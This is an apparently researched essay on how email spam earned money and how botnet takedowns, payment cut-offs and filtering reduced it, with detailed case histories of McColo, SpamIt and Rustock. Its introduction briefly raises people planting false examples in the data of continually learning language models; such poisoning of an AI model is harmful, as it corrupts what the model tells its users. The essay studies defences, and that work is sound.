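# Botnet takedowns, payment cut-offs and sender authentication against email spam, and what they imply for language models that keep learning

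## How email spam made money, and how it is counted

Email spam is unsolicited bulk email, mostly sent to sell something, steal passwords or card details, or infect the recipient's computer. Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008* reported that in July 2010 the security company Symantec classed nine in ten emails as spam. The proportion then fell, and another security company, Kaspersky (2026), put it at 44.99% for 2025. Meanwhile, defenders disconnected the machines that spammers relied on, closed the accounts that spammers' shops used to take card payments, and pressed senders to prove which domain they wrote from. Mail providers also trained classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to separate spam from other mail.

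If a language model keeps learning from its users and the web, people will plant false examples in that material. Its developer can try to make the learning withstand those examples, or can make planting them expensive. Anti-spam workers have tried both kinds of defence. People who want to protect other learning systems still argue over whether botnet takedowns, payment cut-offs or sender authentication did the most to reduce spam.

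### Who takes part in a spam sale

Around 2000 one spammer might have done everything from sending the mail to posting the parcel. By 2010 the work had split into separate trades. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced them from the email to the delivery of the goods. The mail came from a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled remotely by an operator, who either ran his own campaigns or rented the network out. An affiliate program ran the shop, arranged payment and shipping, and paid the spammer a commission, typically 30 to 50% of each sale. The shop's bank, called the acquiring bank, received the customer's card payment over the Visa or MasterCard network. A supplier, often in another country, posted the goods.

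The researchers bought from such shops, and one of their orders shows how the chain worked. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet delivered an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a domain registered nine days earlier. A machine in China looked up the address, and a machine in Brazil served the shop, Pharmacy Express, a brand of the Russian affiliate program Mailien. A payment page on a server in Turkey took the card details, and the money went to an acquiring bank in Baku. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

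Spammers could replace some of these links more easily than others, and the same study found that most of the money passed through a handful of banks. The botnet had itself replaced earlier ways of sending spam. After defenders closed the open relays that spammers used and listed the addresses of known spam machines, spammers moved to computers that nobody had listed yet.

### Where a mail provider can stop a message

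An email provider can refuse a message at several points, some of them before the text arrives. When a machine connects to send mail, the provider sees little more than its IP address, a numerical internet address. The provider can look up that address in a blocklist, a shared list of machines that have recently sent spam, and refuse the connection. If it accepts, the machine sends the addresses of the sender and recipient. The provider can then reject mail to addresses that don't exist and begin to check whether the message comes from the domain it claims (sender authentication). Once the text arrives, a classifier can score it, and the provider rejects the message, files it in a spam folder or puts it in the inbox.

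Yandex 360, a Russian provider, still works in this layered way. Its filter weighs about 10,000 factors, blocks messages it scores as certain spam and moves doubtful ones to the spam folder, according to CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026). It can also recheck a message after delivery if new information about a threat arrives.

Blocklists can identify spam-sending machines quickly. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compared one large blocklist with machines in the Storm botnet in spring 2008. Of 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send, and the rest were listed a median of 1.5 hours after that. Some mail domains accepted almost nothing from a machine once it was listed,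 but others accepted as much as before, and many small domains seemed to have no effective filter at all.

### The profit formula, worked on a real campaign

A spammer's profit on a campaign comes to:

profit = N × d × c × p × m − S

N is the number of messages sent, d is the share that reach an inbox, and c is the number of sales per delivered message. p is the share of orders that the shop manages to charge to a card, m is the spammer's commission on each sale, and S is the cost of sending. The main unknown was c, because it depends on how millions of strangers respond to an email and spammers don't publish their accounts.

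Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam led to attempted purchases by working inside the Storm botnet. A few master servers issued orders, proxy machines relayed them, and worker machines fetched them and sent the mail. The team deliberately infected eight of its own machines, which Storm then used as proxies. It rewrote the orders passing through them so that messages advertising Storm's pharmacy linked to a copy the researchers ran. Visitors could browse and fill a cart, but the checkout button returned an error page. The team also added its own test addresses to the mailing lists to see which messages reached an inbox, and excluded visits from the automated crawlers that security companies send to spam sites.

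Over 26 days the workers received 347,590,389 pharmacy addresses, counting repeats, and mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million messages, or 23.8%. The copied shop had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors reached the purchase page. Their carts, all but one of them for male-enhancement products, were worth $2,731.88. People often describe this result as 28 sales from 350 million emails, but nobody paid, and at a real shop some of the 28 might have given up or had their card refused.

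In the formula, N × d × c is 28, so one order took about 12.4 million messages. The experiment could not measure d and c separately, because nobody could see how many messages reached inboxes across thousands of mail systems. In the test accounts, Gmail let 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo 0.00173%, and Hotmail none. If every provider had filtered as Gmail did, fewer than 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and more than four in ten recipients would have had to click to produce the 10,522 visits, which is not believable. Most of the visitors probably had mailboxes with much weaker filtering, though some may have found the messages in their spam folders.

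The experiment tested no cards, so p is assumed to be 1. If m is half the average order, about $49, the spammer earns roughly $1,366. The going price for sending spam was a little under $80 per million messages, so S is about $27,800. The campaign loses about $26,400 and would break even only if sending cost $3.93 per million.

Storm still kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were probably advertising for themselves and paid no one for delivery, so S was only the wages of perhaps two or three programmers. The eight proxies covered about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending, before the affiliate program's cut. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers against applying these rates to other campaigns, and the count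 of 28 is so small that chance alone could easily have made it 19 or 40.

All filters lower d. A takedown disconnects or seizes machines that the spammer depends on, which lowers N and raises S because the operator must rent new servers or infect new computers. Payment interventions use complaints to the card networks to get a shop's card accounts closed, which lowers p. They may also lower m if the affiliate program passes the price of a replacement account on to its spammers.

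The variables interact, though. Split the cost of sending into a fixed part F and a cost s for each message, and the formula becomes:

profit = N × (d × c × p × m − s) − F

For the Storm campaign, d × c × p × m comes to $3.93 per million messages. A better filter that halves d also halves this amount. A customer who rents a botnet at $80 per million messages was already losing money. An owner whose s is close to zero still gains from every extra message, and can recover the lost income by sending twice as many. Kanich and colleagues describe this as part of the history of spam, in which content filters pushed spammers to send more. Better filtering can therefore increase the amount of spam on the network without changing how much reaches inboxes.

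Spammers can respond to a partial cut in p in the same way. If the share of orders that go through is halved, a spammer with cheap capacity can double N. The two cases differ in how many places a defender must act. d is an average over thousands of mail systems, each with its own filter or none, and the weakest of them seem to have supplied most of the customers. p depended on the few banks that would take the business. A defender who could close the shops' accounts at those banks faster than the shops opened new ones would bring p close to zero everywhere at once, and no increase in N would make up for that. The case for acting on payments rests mainly on this reasoning, which depends on how quickly a shop can find another bank.

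Storm could also replace lost machines by sending fake greeting cards that installed its software. In one such campaign, sent to 83.7 million addresses, the researchers substituted a harmless program, and 316 people ran it. Scaled up, that would have brought Storm between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

### Spam volume, spam share and delivered spam

"Spam levels" can mean three quantities. Spam volume is the number of spam messages sent, usually per day. Spam share is spam as a percentage of all email. Delivered spam is the amount that gets past every check and reaches an inbox, and it is the only one of the three that most users notice.

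A large cut in spam volume can barely change spam's share of all email. If 90 of every 100 emails are spam and half the spam is removed, 45 spam messages remain beside 10 legitimate ones, and the share is still 82%. Dark Reading's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* (2011) reported Symantec figures showing that spam volume in January 2011 was 65.9% lower than a year earlier, while the share had fallen only from 83.9% to 78.6%. If legitimate mail had held steady, the share would have dropped to about 64%. Either legitimate mail also halved in a year, which is hard to believe, or the two figures came from inconsistent estimates.

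Data from SenderBase, a separate monitoring network run by Cisco, contained a similar puzzle. In *Spam Volumes In 2010*, Atkins (2011) charted a steady fall in SenderBase's spam volume through the second half of 2010. A reader replied that spam's share of email in the same data had stayed between 85.1% and 85.8% throughout, as though all email were shrinking.

Delivered spam follows volume more directly. Cisco's *Spam Hits Three Year High Water Mark* gives the example of a filter that stops 99.9% of spam, letting through one message out of 1,000 and two out of 2,000. A takedown that halves volume therefore halves the spam users see, even if filters don't improve. A better classifier can clear spam from inboxes without changing its volume or its share of email.

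In the independent *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested ten commercial products and one open-source filter on streams of wanted and unwanted mail. Such a test can rank filters, but it uses a sample of mail and does not measure how much spam is sent worldwide.

### The figures from 2008 to 2026

Symantec has the longest series across the peak. By late 2011 it was calculating spam's share of email from some 8 billion messages it processed each day, according to Channel Daily News. Dark Reading's *Rustock Most Prolific Botnet* gives the annual averages for 2009 and 2010. History of Information's copy of a Symantec blog post gives the daily volumes for July 2010 and June 2011. Later figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Last Year Saw Less Spam, But Only Because Hackers Are Getting Smarter* (2013) and a monthly Symantec report (2013).

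| Period | Spam share | Spam volume per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 88% | | Dark Reading |
| 2010 | 89.1% | | Dark Reading |
| July 2010 | 90% | 230 billion | History of Information |
| June 2011 | 72.9% | 39.2 billion | History of Information |
| November 2011 | 70.5% | | Scientific American |
| 2012 | 69% | 30 billion | SiliconANGLE |
| October to December 2013 | 62 to 68% | | Symantec |
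| 2025 (another vendor) | 44.99% | | Kaspersky |

The series has a break in June 2011, when Symantec first merged two spam reports that it had previously published from different data, according to IT Business Edge's *June 2011 Spam and Phishing Report* (2011). The 72.9% in the table comes from that first merged edition.

The well-known figure of 230 billion spam messages a day in July 2010 is also doubtful. That month Symantec reported that spam with shortened links had peaked on 30 April at 23.4 billion messages, or 18% of all spam (Dark Reading, *Average daily values also show a significant increase*, 2010). That implies about 130 billion spam messages that day, so volume would have had to rise by about three quarters by July to reach 230 billion. But Google's *Q3'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that its Postini service, which handled more than 3 billion emails a day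 for businesses, recorded 16% less spam in the third quarter of 2010 than in the second.

The Symantec post put spam volume at about 100 billion messages a day at the end of September 2010, when the affiliate program SpamIt closed. About two thirds of the decline to mid-2011 came before that closure if the starting figure is 230 billion a day, but only one third if it is 130 billion.

Percentage changes can make a recovery in spam look larger than it was. Google's spam count fell by 70% when the hosting company McColo lost its internet connection in November 2008. Google's *2008* (2009) reported a 156% rise since then, but because that rise was measured from the lower level, it brought spam back to only about three quarters of its level before the disconnection.

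Spam volume rose again after 2011. Cisco reported that it peaked above 200 billion messages in March 2014, at least double the usual level of the preceding months and the highest since late 2010. Cisco's post gives this as a monthly figure, probably by mistake for a daily one. Two hundred billion a month is less than 7 billion a day, whereas Cisco's IronPort business had estimated over 120 billion a day in 2008.

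No one appears to have published a measured worldwide figure for spam's share of email in 2026, and counts from two Russian providers for the first half of the year conflict. Yandex 360 handled 50 billion messages, 12% more than a year before. It blocked 73% more harmful mail during processing and sent 5.7 billion messages to spam folders, up 3%. Mail blocked over 12 billion spam and malicious messages, 14% fewer than a year before, according to CNews' *Спама стало меньше, но новых угроз — больше* (2026). A press text from the German testing institute AV-TEST, in Mittelstand Cafe's *Phishing* (2026), gives a figure of about 390 billion emails a day, just under half of them spam. It gives no method and deserves little weight. If it were roughly right, the volume of spam would now be almost as high as Symantec's peak figure, and the fall since 2010 would be mostly a fall in spam's share of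 a much larger volume of email.

Symantec's 90% and Kaspersky's 44.99% don't show that spam halved, because the two companies watched different customers. They may also have counted different things, since Kaspersky's category includes scams, phishing and malware as well as advertising. The share also depends on where a company counts. If the messages from Storm's pharmacy campaign had arrived alongside 100 million legitimate ones, a company counting every attempted delivery would have reported a spam share of 78%, while a company counting only what mail servers accepted would have reported 45%. Even one company's figure is partly guesswork, as a former SenderBase project leader conceded under Cisco's post, because Cisco does not see all of the world's mail.

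### The claim and its rivals

The common account credits the fall mostly to takedowns, payment interventions and sender authentication, and less to classifier accuracy. Symantec leaned that way in a 2011 post, citing SpamIt's closure, the dismantling of the Rustock botnet in March 2011 and closer attention from the police. It added that the July 2010 peak may have been too high to last because there were too few customers. In the formula, c would then fall as N grows. The Storm data make this plausible, because only 61.5% of the pharmacy addresses were distinct, so many people received the same pitch repeatedly.

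Better filters are a rival explanation. If d falls far enough, even an owner with free capacity cannot cover the fixed costs and quits. Kanich and colleagues thought margins might be thin enough for this, at least in the one pharmacy campaign they measured. Gradual improvements in filtering would cause a slow decline, with delivered spam falling first and the volume sent falling later, if at all.

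The other rival explanation is that spammers found more profitable work. Martin (2011), in *Spam levels take a nose dive*, noted that attacks which knock websites offline with floods of traffic had increased while spam fell, and botnets can carry out both. Symantec's *November sees a four-fold increase in the number of daily targeted attacks* (2011) described spammers turning to social media and more targeted approaches. If a botnet could earn money elsewhere, using it to send spam means giving up that income, which belongs in S. S can rise in this way without any anti-spam work. But a takedown or a closed account would also drive spammers into other work, so evidence that they moved does not by itself show which explanation is right.

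Dates are a better guide, because neither rival explanation easily accounts for a drop in volume that starts on the day someone disconnects a network. Both could explain part of the drop in the summer of 2010, which began before SpamIt closed and before the Rustock takedown.

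## The disconnection of McColo in November 2008

Spam volume fell by more than half on the afternoon of Tuesday 11 November 2008. Two network companies had just stopped carrying traffic for McColo, a small web-hosting firm in San Jose, California, where spammers kept the servers that directed several large botnets. The timing leaves little doubt that the disconnection caused the drop. People who measured the drop disagreed about its size, partly because they counted spam at different points on its way to the inbox.

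### How McColo lost its connection

Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, had spent about four months collecting evidence against McColo, according to IT Pro's *Worldwide spam spewing server taken down*. He took the evidence, some of it supplied by security researchers, to the two companies that linked McColo to the rest of the internet, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, and both withdrew service. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reported that staff at Cisco's IronPort business saw the connection go down at 1:30 p.m. California time and spam drop immediately.

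The two companies acted without a criminal case. *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008) cites a federal official who said that investigators had looked at McColo but struggled to build a case that would convince a jury. Hurricane Electric told Krebs that it checked blocklists for its customers' addresses, but that these lists would not have exposed the control servers, the machines that send botnets their orders. The lists record spam senders, and the spam came from infected PCs elsewhere. In *Another one bytes the dust*, Spamhaus, which runs several widely used blocklists, complained that it and others had warned about McColo for years.

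McColo briefly came back online on Saturday 15 November, when it bought capacity from a reseller on the network of Telia, a European provider, and its botnets began sending spam again. According to Spamhaus, Telia cancelled the connection within hours. Spam had stopped when McColo went down and resumed when it returned, so coincidence is very unlikely. While McColo was back online, the operators of the Rustock botnet regained between 10,000 and 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 machines, according to an estimate by the security company FireEye that Krebs reported. They pointed these machines to a server in Russia.

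### Why cutting off one host silenced machines worldwide

A machine in a typical spam botnet contacts a control server, receives a batch of addresses and a message to send, reports which deliveries failed, and requests more. If the server doesn't respond, the machine can't send spam because it has no addresses or message.

An infected machine also needs a way to find its control server. In *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, John, Moshchuk and colleagues (2009) ran captured copies of seven spam programs in isolation at the University of Washington and watched how each got its instructions. Rustock, Srizbi and Pushdo had the numerical address of a control server written into the program, and Mega-D had a fixed domain name. One copy of Rustock used the same address for all 164 days on which the team saw it active. A single block of internet addresses contained control servers for all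 four botnets, and many of those servers were at McColo.

A fixed address is simple and works well as long as nobody disconnects the server. The Storm botnet was more robust because its machines found their instructions through a peer-to-peer network.

According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), six major botnets lost their controllers. Their machines remained infected. A week later FireEye (2008) counted more than 450,000 internet addresses still trying to reach Srizbi's disconnected servers. The count probably overstates the number of machines, since many home computers change address daily. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found that spam fell in 87% of the regions that sent it.

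### How large the drop was

Estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%, and IronPort alone supplied several. *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) reported IronPort's estimate that spam had fallen by about 66% by Tuesday evening. IronPort told Computerworld that volume had dropped 41%, from an October average of 190 billion messages a day to 112 billion. Four weeks later, Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008) reported IronPort figures of 153 billion for the day of the disconnection and 64.1 billion immediately afterwards.

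Much of this spread comes from different starting points. A fall to 64.1 billion is 58% measured from 153 billion and 66% from the October average. The 153 billion figure may be low because McColo was already offline for part of that day, and the 41% figure probably mixes hours before and after the cut.

Other counts of attempted deliveries show falls in a similar range. Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60%. The monthly average at the reporting service SpamCop fell from 30.1 messages a second to 11.9, also about 60%, according to Dark Reading's *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*. Google's figure for its business customers was 70%.

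Spamhaus attributed the very low figures to where people had measured spam. Some providers counted only the spam left after their blocklists had refused known spam machines. Suppose a provider gets 1,000 spam attempts a day, 700 from McColo's botnets. Its blocklist refuses 650 of those 700 but only 100 of the other 300, so 250 messages get past it. After the disconnection, only the 200 from other sources get past. Attempts have fallen by 70%, but the count after the blocklist has fallen by only 20%.

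Spamhaus added that anyone whose delivered spam had fallen by more than 30% should start filtering at the connection. Spamhaus publishes blocklists, so it had an interest in giving this advice, but Microsoft's experience points the same way. According to Microsoft's *Major spam operation goes offline, spam plummets*, mail reaching its inbound servers dropped by 40% in a day, while the amount it delivered to users "pretty much stayed the same". That was a quick check of all delivered mail, which could easily have missed a fall in a small amount of spam.

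### What one British provider received

Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked whether the disconnection had removed only the spam that was easy to block. He examined incoming mail from 6 October to 24 November 2008 at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, both individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. Legitimate mail hardly changed, staying between 1.1 and 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. Before 11 November, total spam swung widely from day to day, which Clayton took as a sign that a few large senders sent much of it. After that date, it was much lower and steadier.

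The provider ran several lightweight checks on mail before a commercial content filter examined the text. Depending on the customer's domain, it refused mail from address ranges on a Spamhaus list, temporarily turned away unknown senders to see whether they would retry, or rejected machines that broke the rules of the mail protocol. These checks caught between 32% and 56% of spam, depending on the day, before the disconnection and a steadier 43% or so afterwards.

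For a few customers, the provider also rejected mail to addresses that did not exist. This rule alone discarded 900,000 messages on some days in October and early November, but about 50,000 a day after McColo went down. The botnets at McColo had evidently been sending enormous amounts of mail to dead or guessed addresses. In the profit formula, those messages increased N, the number sent, but not the number that reached an inbox.

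Blocklists also became less effective. For another small group of customers, the provider refused mail from individually listed machines, and these refusals fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. Clayton had usable data on them only for the first half of November, because the provider was adjusting the blocking rule during the study.

Clayton gives no overall percentage for the fall in spam at this provider, but Spamhaus's figure of 60% allows a rough calculation. Of every 100 spam messages before the disconnection, the checks that need little computing stopped between 32 and 56. Afterwards 40 messages remained, and the same checks stopped about 17 of them. So these checks had already been stopping between 15 and 39 of the 60 missing messages, and the content filter would have caught most of the others.

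This is a weaker result than some readers took from the study. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reported a much smaller reduction at the content filter than at the earlier checks. On the same rough assumptions, that is true if the earlier checks had been catching 56%, because the number they catch then falls by about 70% and the filter's load by about half. If they had been catching only 32%, the filter's load falls by more than the number they catch. After the disconnection they caught 43%, close to the middle of their previous range. The strongest evidence that easily caught spam disappeared first comes from the two special rules, which covered few customers.

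Clayton also did not measure how much spam got through the content filter and reached inboxes. Halving spam volume halves delivered spam only if the lost messages were as hard to stop as the ones that remain. In his data, much of the spam from McColo's botnets seems to have been easier to stop than the rest, so customers of well-filtered providers gained less than the headlines suggested.

Adam O'Donnell of Cloudmark, whose filter Clayton's provider used, told Krebs that people with good filters probably saw no benefit, while those with marginal ones saw a significant drop in spam. The Storm experiment suggested that most of the spammers' customers had weakly filtered mailboxes. If that held for other botnets, the disconnection removed spam mainly from the mailboxes where it earned money. Better classifiers at the big providers could not have done that, since they protect only those providers'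 users.

### How spam came back

Spam began rising again after about two weeks, but it did not return to its earlier level at the same time in all the places that had recorded the fall. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) tracked two sites for months, and Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) covers the company's business customers.

| Where measured | Fall | Level afterwards | Source |
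|---|---|---|---|
| IronPort, worldwide estimate | 58% | 63% of the earlier level on 9 December 2008 | Computerworld |
| University of Washington | almost 60% | about 80% by February 2009 | John and colleagues |
| Google's business customers | 70% | fully back in the second half of March 2009 | Google |
| A research network site | 40 to 50% | almost fully back in April 2009 | Mori and colleagues |
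| A company in Tokyo | 40 to 50% | about half its peak for over four months, still lower in early May 2009 | Mori and colleagues |

Hines (2009), in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, writes that Symantec reported full recovery at the start of February, earlier than any of these. IronPort's 63% also depends on its low starting figure, and the level on 9 December was only 51% of the October average.

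Google's spam count fell to 30% of its old level after the cut, then rose to about 77% in late January and 100% around 20 March. Assuming a straight line between each of these points, the disconnection prevented roughly as much spam as a complete halt of six weeks would have. That is a large effect for one reporter's investigation and two companies' decisions, even though it was temporary.

The recovery in total spam does not show what happened to individual botnets. Srizbi had been the largest, and its programmers had prepared for the loss of its servers. An infected machine that could not reach its usual address generated a list of domain names by a fixed rule, with new names every three days, and tried each one. FireEye worked out the rule and registered several hundred of the names before the criminals could. Keizer (2008) reported in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*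 that FireEye then stopped because of the cost. On 25 November Srizbi's operators registered the next five names, directed the machines to servers in Estonia and installed a new version of the program. About 100,000 machines could reach those servers for about 13 hours, according to The Register (2008). An Estonian provider then cut the servers off.

Srizbi never regained its earlier share of spam. Mori and colleagues could recognise its machines by the unusual way they opened connections. The old version disappeared on the day of the disconnection and did not return. The new version reappeared about two weeks later but spread less widely. In February 2009 Microsoft added Srizbi to the tool that removes malicious software from Windows computers. At the Tokyo company, Srizbi's share of spam fell from 30–45% in spring and summer 2008 to 2–8% in the first three months of 2009.

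Joe Stewart, a botnet researcher at the security company SecureWorks, told Computerworld in December 2008 that Mega-D was back at its original strength and that botnets less affected by McColo's disconnection had gained customers. One of these, Xarvester, had entered the top three with at least 130,000 machines. Stewart suspected that Srizbi's operators had weighed the cost of regaining a shrinking network against the cost of building a new one. Rustock also looked finished to him at the time, but it recovered and sent spam until it was seized in March 2011.

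The disconnection did lasting damage to one operator and much less to the trade as a whole. A spammer who rents a botnet can switch to another within days and loses little money, time or sales. An operator who must infect hundreds of thousands of computers again loses far more. For a while McColo was a chokepoint, a resource that many attackers share and cannot quickly replace, because several of the largest botnets happened to depend on it at once. But other companies sold hosting, and operators could avoid all relying on the same host again.

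Rebuilding the botnets also exposed the public to more malicious software. Spamhaus predicted that the gangs would send more of it to replace the machines they had lost. Google saw virus-carrying spam rise ninefold between February and March 2009, though it remained well below the peaks of the previous summer.

Closing other suspect hosts had far less effect. When Intercage, another Californian company, went offline in September 2008, IronPort saw spam return to its earlier level within three days. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the provider 3FN went down in 2009, and within two days after Real Host went down. Anti-spam workers then began to attack botnets directly. They crippled Mega-D in late 2009 and several others, including Waledac, in early 2010. Google's spam count for the first quarter of 2010 was 12%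 lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier, and Google concluded that spammers had plenty of other botnets to buy or rent.

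## The closure of SpamIt in 2010 and the seizure of Rustock in 2011

After McColo was shut down, spammers replaced their lost botnets by renting others. SpamIt, the business that paid many of them, closed in the autumn of 2010, and the following March they lost Rustock, the largest botnet. Symantec's estimates of spam volume fell by roughly three quarters or more between mid-2010 and the week after the Rustock seizure. Police and researchers also acted against two other botnets between late August and late October 2010, the same period in which SpamIt closed. People who have tried to separate the effects of these events have reached different answers.

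### Cutwail, August 2010

In late August 2010 researchers disconnected control servers of Cutwail, a botnet also known as Pushdo. Spam volume fell by 15% between 15 and 30 August, according to Kaspersky Lab's *A Short, Sharp Shock for Spam*, while spam's share of email fell by only about two percentage points. Many of Cutwail's infected machines were in the United States, and in September American computers sent about a third as much spam as before. Machines in Europe and Brazil made up part of the difference.

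Cutwail's operators recovered. Krebs on Security's *Pharma Wars* (2012) described Cutwail as the busiest spam botnet in the world, with about 22% of daily spam volume.

### Why SpamIt closed

SpamIt was the affiliate program behind many of the "Canadian Pharmacy" shops that spam advertised. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analyzes a copy of its database, which rivals had leaked. Between June 2007 and April 2010, SpamIt had 484 affiliates and about 535,000 customers, whose cards it charged $92 million. The affiliates of SpamIt and two other pharmacy programs included the operators of the Rustock, Mega-D, Grum and Storm botnets.

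In late September 2010 SpamIt announced on its home page that it would stop accepting affiliates' traffic on 1 October. It promised to pay what it owed them, advised them to move to other programs, and blamed "numerous negative events" and growing attention. Krebs on Security (2010) lists some events that SpamIt may have meant. In October 2009 the home page of SpamIt's forum briefly redirected visitors to the website of the FSB, Russia's security service, which suggested that investigators had got in. In December a Russian magazine named the alleged leader of GlavMed, SpamIt's sister program. An anti-spam blog pointed out that SpamIt had lost its ability to take MasterCard payments the same month. From June 2010 someone was offering the program's database to an anti-spam researcher, according to Krebs on Security (2011).

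Russian investigators opened a case against Igor Gusev on 21 September, six days before SpamIt stopped, according to Help Net Security's *Alleged spam kingpin under investigation*. They considered him the central figure in SpamIt, but his lawyer denied that he owned it. Help Net Security also dates SpamIt's closure announcement to two weeks before the shutdown, which would be before the case opened. But on 27 September Krebs described the notice as a few days old. If he was right, the case could have prompted the announcement.

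SpamIt may also have been short of money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security researcher reveals that pharma spam may no longer be profitable* describes leaked chats, apparently between Gusev and his alleged deputy, about financial problems in the business.

SpamIt's operators shut it down themselves, without any seizure or disconnection, under some mixture of publicity, police interest and trouble with payments. The evidence is not enough to tell which mattered most. The broader campaign to close spammers' merchant accounts came after most of the 2010 drop in spam.

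### How botnets stopped without losing a server

SpamIt stopped crediting affiliates for sales on 1 October. In the profit formula, this cut m, the commission on each sale, to zero for every message that carried a SpamIt link, however many machines the spammer controlled. To start earning again, he had to join another program, load its links and advertisements into his control servers, and trust strangers to pay him.

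Rustock's spam nearly stopped at once. Krebs on Security (2010) reported on 4 October that the security company M86 had seen total spam fall by about 40% since the start of the month and attributed this to Rustock. McAfee measured a 27% fall but attributed it to Cutwail. M86 then rechecked its data and still found no Rustock spam in its traps, which are addresses that exist only to catch spam. eWeek's *Largest Canadian Pharmacy Spammer Spamit Shuts Down* reported that Cisco had measured a 20% fall and had seen no Canadian Pharmacy spam since 4 October.

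Kaspersky's figures suggest a smaller effect. The spam volume it measured had fallen 15% from its mid-August level by the end of August, and nearly a quarter by 24 October. That is a fall of about 12% between the last two dates, the period in which SpamIt closed, although volume may have dipped further and partly recovered in between.

M86's explanation was that Rustock's operator had rented the botnet to SpamIt affiliates who had not yet found another program. Payment records suggest a more direct connection. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Hunting Rustock Controllers* (2011) traced the rent on about a third of Rustock's control servers to an online payment account that one of SpamIt's top ten earners also used. That affiliate shared contact details with two other leading accounts, and the three together earned nearly $2.14 million in commissions over three and a half years. If their owner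 ran Rustock, he lost his own commissions as well as some tenants when SpamIt closed.

McCoy and colleagues give a reason to doubt that SpamIt's closure could matter for long. An affiliate could change programs at will or work for several at once, so losing one would not leave his botnet without a program to advertise. The three accounts had already registered with a rival program, Rx-Promotion. But they earned only about $200,000 there in 2010, or roughly $17,000 a month, compared with an average of $51,000 a month at SpamIt. Matching the old income was probably much harder than signing up elsewhere.

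The content of spam that autumn supports this. Kaspersky reported that pharmacy advertisements fell from 31% of spam to 21% within a week of 20 September. Spammers more than doubled their mailings for fake luxury goods, to around 20% of all spam, then cut them to about 5% by the end of October. Casino advertisements passed 15% in early November and had almost vanished by the end of the month. Kaspersky inferred that neither product had sold well.

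Pharmacy spam was rising again by mid-October. On 26 October, Moscow police announced the case against Gusev, and pharmacy advertisements fell to between 8 and 12% of spam in November and December. GlavMed was still open, so the police case probably deterred some spammers who could still have found someone to pay them.

### Bredolab and the quiet Christmas

On 25 October Dutch authorities began disconnecting 143 servers that controlled the Bredolab botnet, and Armenian police arrested its alleged operator, Georg Avanesov. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that he was accused of earning up to $139,000 a month by renting out the botnet, and that he had SpamIt accounts. Investigators estimated that Bredolab had infected 30 million computers. Michel van Eeten, a Dutch researcher, commented on the article that the investigators had probably counted internet addresses rather than computers, and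 that 3 million was more realistic.

After the Bredolab action, Kaspersky saw spam volume fall by a third from its mid-October level and return to that level about ten days later.

According to Krebs on Security (2011), Rustock's output fell again on 25 December, to less than 0.5% of all spam, and two other botnets, Lethic and Xarvester, stopped sending spam within a week. M86 found that Rustock's infected machines were still receiving commands and were clicking on online advertisements to collect fees from the advertisers, a crime called click fraud.

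Softpedia's *World's Largest Spam Botnet Switched to Click Fraud* presented this as a switch from one business to another. But when M86 re-examined its recordings from December, it found the same clicking hidden among the far heavier spam traffic, so Rustock had been doing both and had stopped only the spam. It was sending pill spam again by 10 January. Kaspersky attributed much of the seasonal dip to infected computers that their owners had switched off for the holidays, and thought that some botnet operators had taken time off too. By late January, Kaspersky's spam count was back at the level of the previous September.

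Click fraud is still part of the explanation, because it gave Rustock's operators an income that did not depend on any pharmacy program. With that income, they could afford to wait for someone who paid better.

### How Microsoft seized Rustock

Microsoft spent about six months preparing to disconnect Rustock, according to Krebs on Security (2011). It had already attacked the Waledac botnet in February 2010, when a court gave it control of 276 domain names. That order did not cover physical machines, but Rustock's infected computers contacted more than 100 rented servers, nearly all in the United States.

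Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, used the Lanham Act, the American trademark law, which lets a trademark owner seize counterfeit goods without warning the other side and argue the case at a hearing some days later. Microsoft needed to act without warning because an operator who knew about the case could have moved his machines to new servers before the seizure. Rustock had sent lottery scams that misused Microsoft's name and advertisements that misused Viagra, a trademark of the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer's investigators followed links in the spam and bought the pills. Microsoft argued that the control servers would hold the message templates that carried these trademarks, and a federal court in Washington state authorised the seizure.

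On the morning of 16 March 2011, US marshals, forensic experts and Microsoft staff entered hosting companies in the United States (five companies in seven cities, according to ITPro's *Microsoft takes credit for Rustock shutdown*). That day the Composite Blocking List, which supplies data to Spamhaus, recorded the start of one of Rustock's regular bursts of spam. At 14:45 GMT the botnet's output dropped to almost nothing.

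Hosting companies had little chance of noticing these servers, which lasted 251 days on average. According to Sophos' *Spambot Evolution*, the operators disguised the servers' traffic as posts to an online forum. They also ran software for Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, probably so that an administrator who noticed abuse would blame a stranger using Tor. A reseller who had rented out dozens of the servers told Krebs that he had received only two complaints.

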